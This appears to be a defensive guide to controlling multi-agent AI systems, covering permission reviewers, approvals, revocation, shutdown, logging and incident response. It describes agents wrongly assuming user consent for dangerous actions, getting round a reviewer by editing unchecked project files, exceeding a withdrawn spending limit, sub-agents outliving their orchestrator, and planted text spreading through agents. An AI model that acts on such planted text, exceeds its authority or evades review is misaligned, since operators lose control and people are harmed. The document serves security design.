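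The 17% represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of the system with requests that were deliberately unclear about scope or risk. It missed most unauthorized actions, partly because agents often got the same result by editing project files, which the reviewer doesn't check. Ambiguous requests are probably rarer in normal use, but the unchecked edits still matter because an attacker needs only one way around the reviewer.

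Auto mode's perfect score in the commissioned injection test is limited evidence that the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attack attempts against Anthropic's latest models succeeded without the reviewer.

The company could use a reviewing model for frequent actions with limited consequences, such as emails to a small team, so that its staff can concentrate on reviewing mass emails. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. The ban on sending restricted records to uncleared staff should remain a fixed rule.

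### Approvals that stretch from one agent to another

Suppose the manager approves an email to the team. The orchestrator tells the notification agent that the manager has approved "the update", and the notification agent sends different text to a longer list of recipients. Nobody approved that email, but both agents have a record of an approval.

Claude Code tries to catch this by reviewing each task when the main agent delegates it. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions when the sub-agent returns its results, but this second review can only add a warning. Planted tasks still got past Claude Code's reviewer in the study by He and colleagues, so these reviews aren't enough on their own.

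The company can tie each approval to an email's exact text and recipients, and let an agent use the approval only once. Just before sending the email, the email service would check that it matches the approval. *Risks and Controls* similarly recommends checking authorisation at every privileged action, especially after a hand-over or delay.

### Stopping agents that are already running

If an agent checks its permissions only at the start of a task, withdrawing them later has no effect. *Risks and Controls* describes a buyer who lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent doesn't check again and closes a deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation, the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

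Short-lived credentials limit the delay between withdrawing an agent's access and the agent losing it, and checking permissions on every call removes that delay. The platform should also cancel any emails still waiting to go out, because an agent may have queued them before it lost permission.

Sub-agents can keep running after the orchestrator that started them stops. *Risks and Controls* recommends recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator sends its sub-agents a stop signal when it shuts down. It also recommends a time limit for each agent and a cap on how many can run at once. These limits matter because an orchestrator may never send the signal if it crashes or an attacker controls it.

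It would be safer for the platform to record which agent started which and stop all of them itself. The joint guidance supports this by recommending a trusted registry of agents, which operators regularly compare with the agents that are running. The platform should deny access to any agent that isn't in the registry.

### What a record must contain

If a false alarm reaches the whole staff, investigators have to reconstruct how it happened. They need answers to four questions:

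| Question | What the platform should record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whose request was it? | The user, the session and the original wording | A manager asked for a summary of complaints |
| What did the agents read? | Each source, its author and the version they read | One complaint contained planted text |
| Which agent passed what to which? | The sender, the recipient, the time and the exact message | The database agent's answer went to the orchestrator, which wrote the email task |
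| Why did the platform allow the action? | The rule and its version, the credential, and any approval with what the approver was shown | An outdated rule let any manager email all staff |

The record should identify each running copy of an agent, because two copies of the notification agent may be working for different people. *Risks and Controls* also recommends logging how an agent interpreted what it received, which can show where a mistake began. A model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong, so investigators should rely more on messages and tool calls.

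Even a complete record may not show that any one agent caused the harm. The important step can be hard to find among many others, or the harm may come from several actions that were each reasonable. *Risks and Controls* therefore recommends deciding in advance who is accountable for the system.

Agents should not be able to change the logs, and the joint guidance says a person should review any request to delete them. The logs also need their own access controls because they may contain the same salaries and social security numbers as the restricted tables. If a supplier's agent was involved, each organisation will have only its own part of the record. The two can agree beforehand to use shared identities and sign their logs. A signature prevents the supplier from later denying what it recorded, but it doesn't prove that the log is accurate.

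### The order of response

The joint guidance asks organisations to develop and test procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent, but it leaves the detailed steps to them. A sensible order for the company would be:

1. Stop the agents and their credentials. This includes API keys, OAuth grants and sessions that are still logged in, because an attacker may have copied them.
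2. Find every agent and memory that the planted text reached.
3. Clear the stored copies.
4. Notify the people and organisations affected.

The company should first disable the credentials, because data could keep leaving during the investigation. It should then preserve the logs and a copy of each memory store before anyone changes them.

For the second step, investigators can repeat the marking procedure from the company's map, but use the logs to follow what the agents actually read and wrote. To narrow the search, they can leave out messages that an agent wrote before reading the planted text.

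The third step must cover the original complaint, shared files and scheduled tasks as well as the agents' memories, because any leftover copy could restart the spread. The company may find it easier to restore the memories from a backup made before the first agent read the text. Before issuing new credentials, it should fix the rule that allowed the attack.

The company may have to start notifying people earlier. Staff who received a false alarm need a correction at once, and the law may require notice of a data breach before the investigation is finished. The company should also warn any supplier whose agent received the planted text, since it can't search the supplier's systems. *Risks and Controls* recommends that organisations with connected agents agree on a joint response plan in advance.

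### What OWASP and governments ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software security risks, covers threats such as hijacked goals, abuse of privileges, poisoned memory and insecure messages between agents in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*. The company can use the list to look for gaps in its map and its tests. The government guidance focuses more on what an operator should do, such as deciding who approves actions and how to stop an agent.

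The US and UK agencies both signed the joint guidance, so their advice overlaps heavily. In it, they advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this advice would rule out giving the company's database agent access to social security numbers, even with every defence in place.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on August 20, 2026, that takes a more graduated approach. According to Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, organisations should first decide whether an agent will only make suggestions, act with a person's approval or act alone. Agents with more freedom need stronger controls. For riskier uses, the agency recommends a robust sandbox that blocks network connections by default where possible, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for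 Agentic AI Systems*.

The agency also wants organisations to be able to halt agents immediately in an emergency, if necessary by cutting their access to the network and the model. Human approval is no substitute, because agents may act faster than people can review their actions. The agency had raised this problem in earlier advice, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

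The joint guidance relies more on agents checking one another. It suggests that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The company should be careful about relying on approval by agents alone. *Risks and Controls* cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Three agents built on the same model could therefore all approve the same harmful email.
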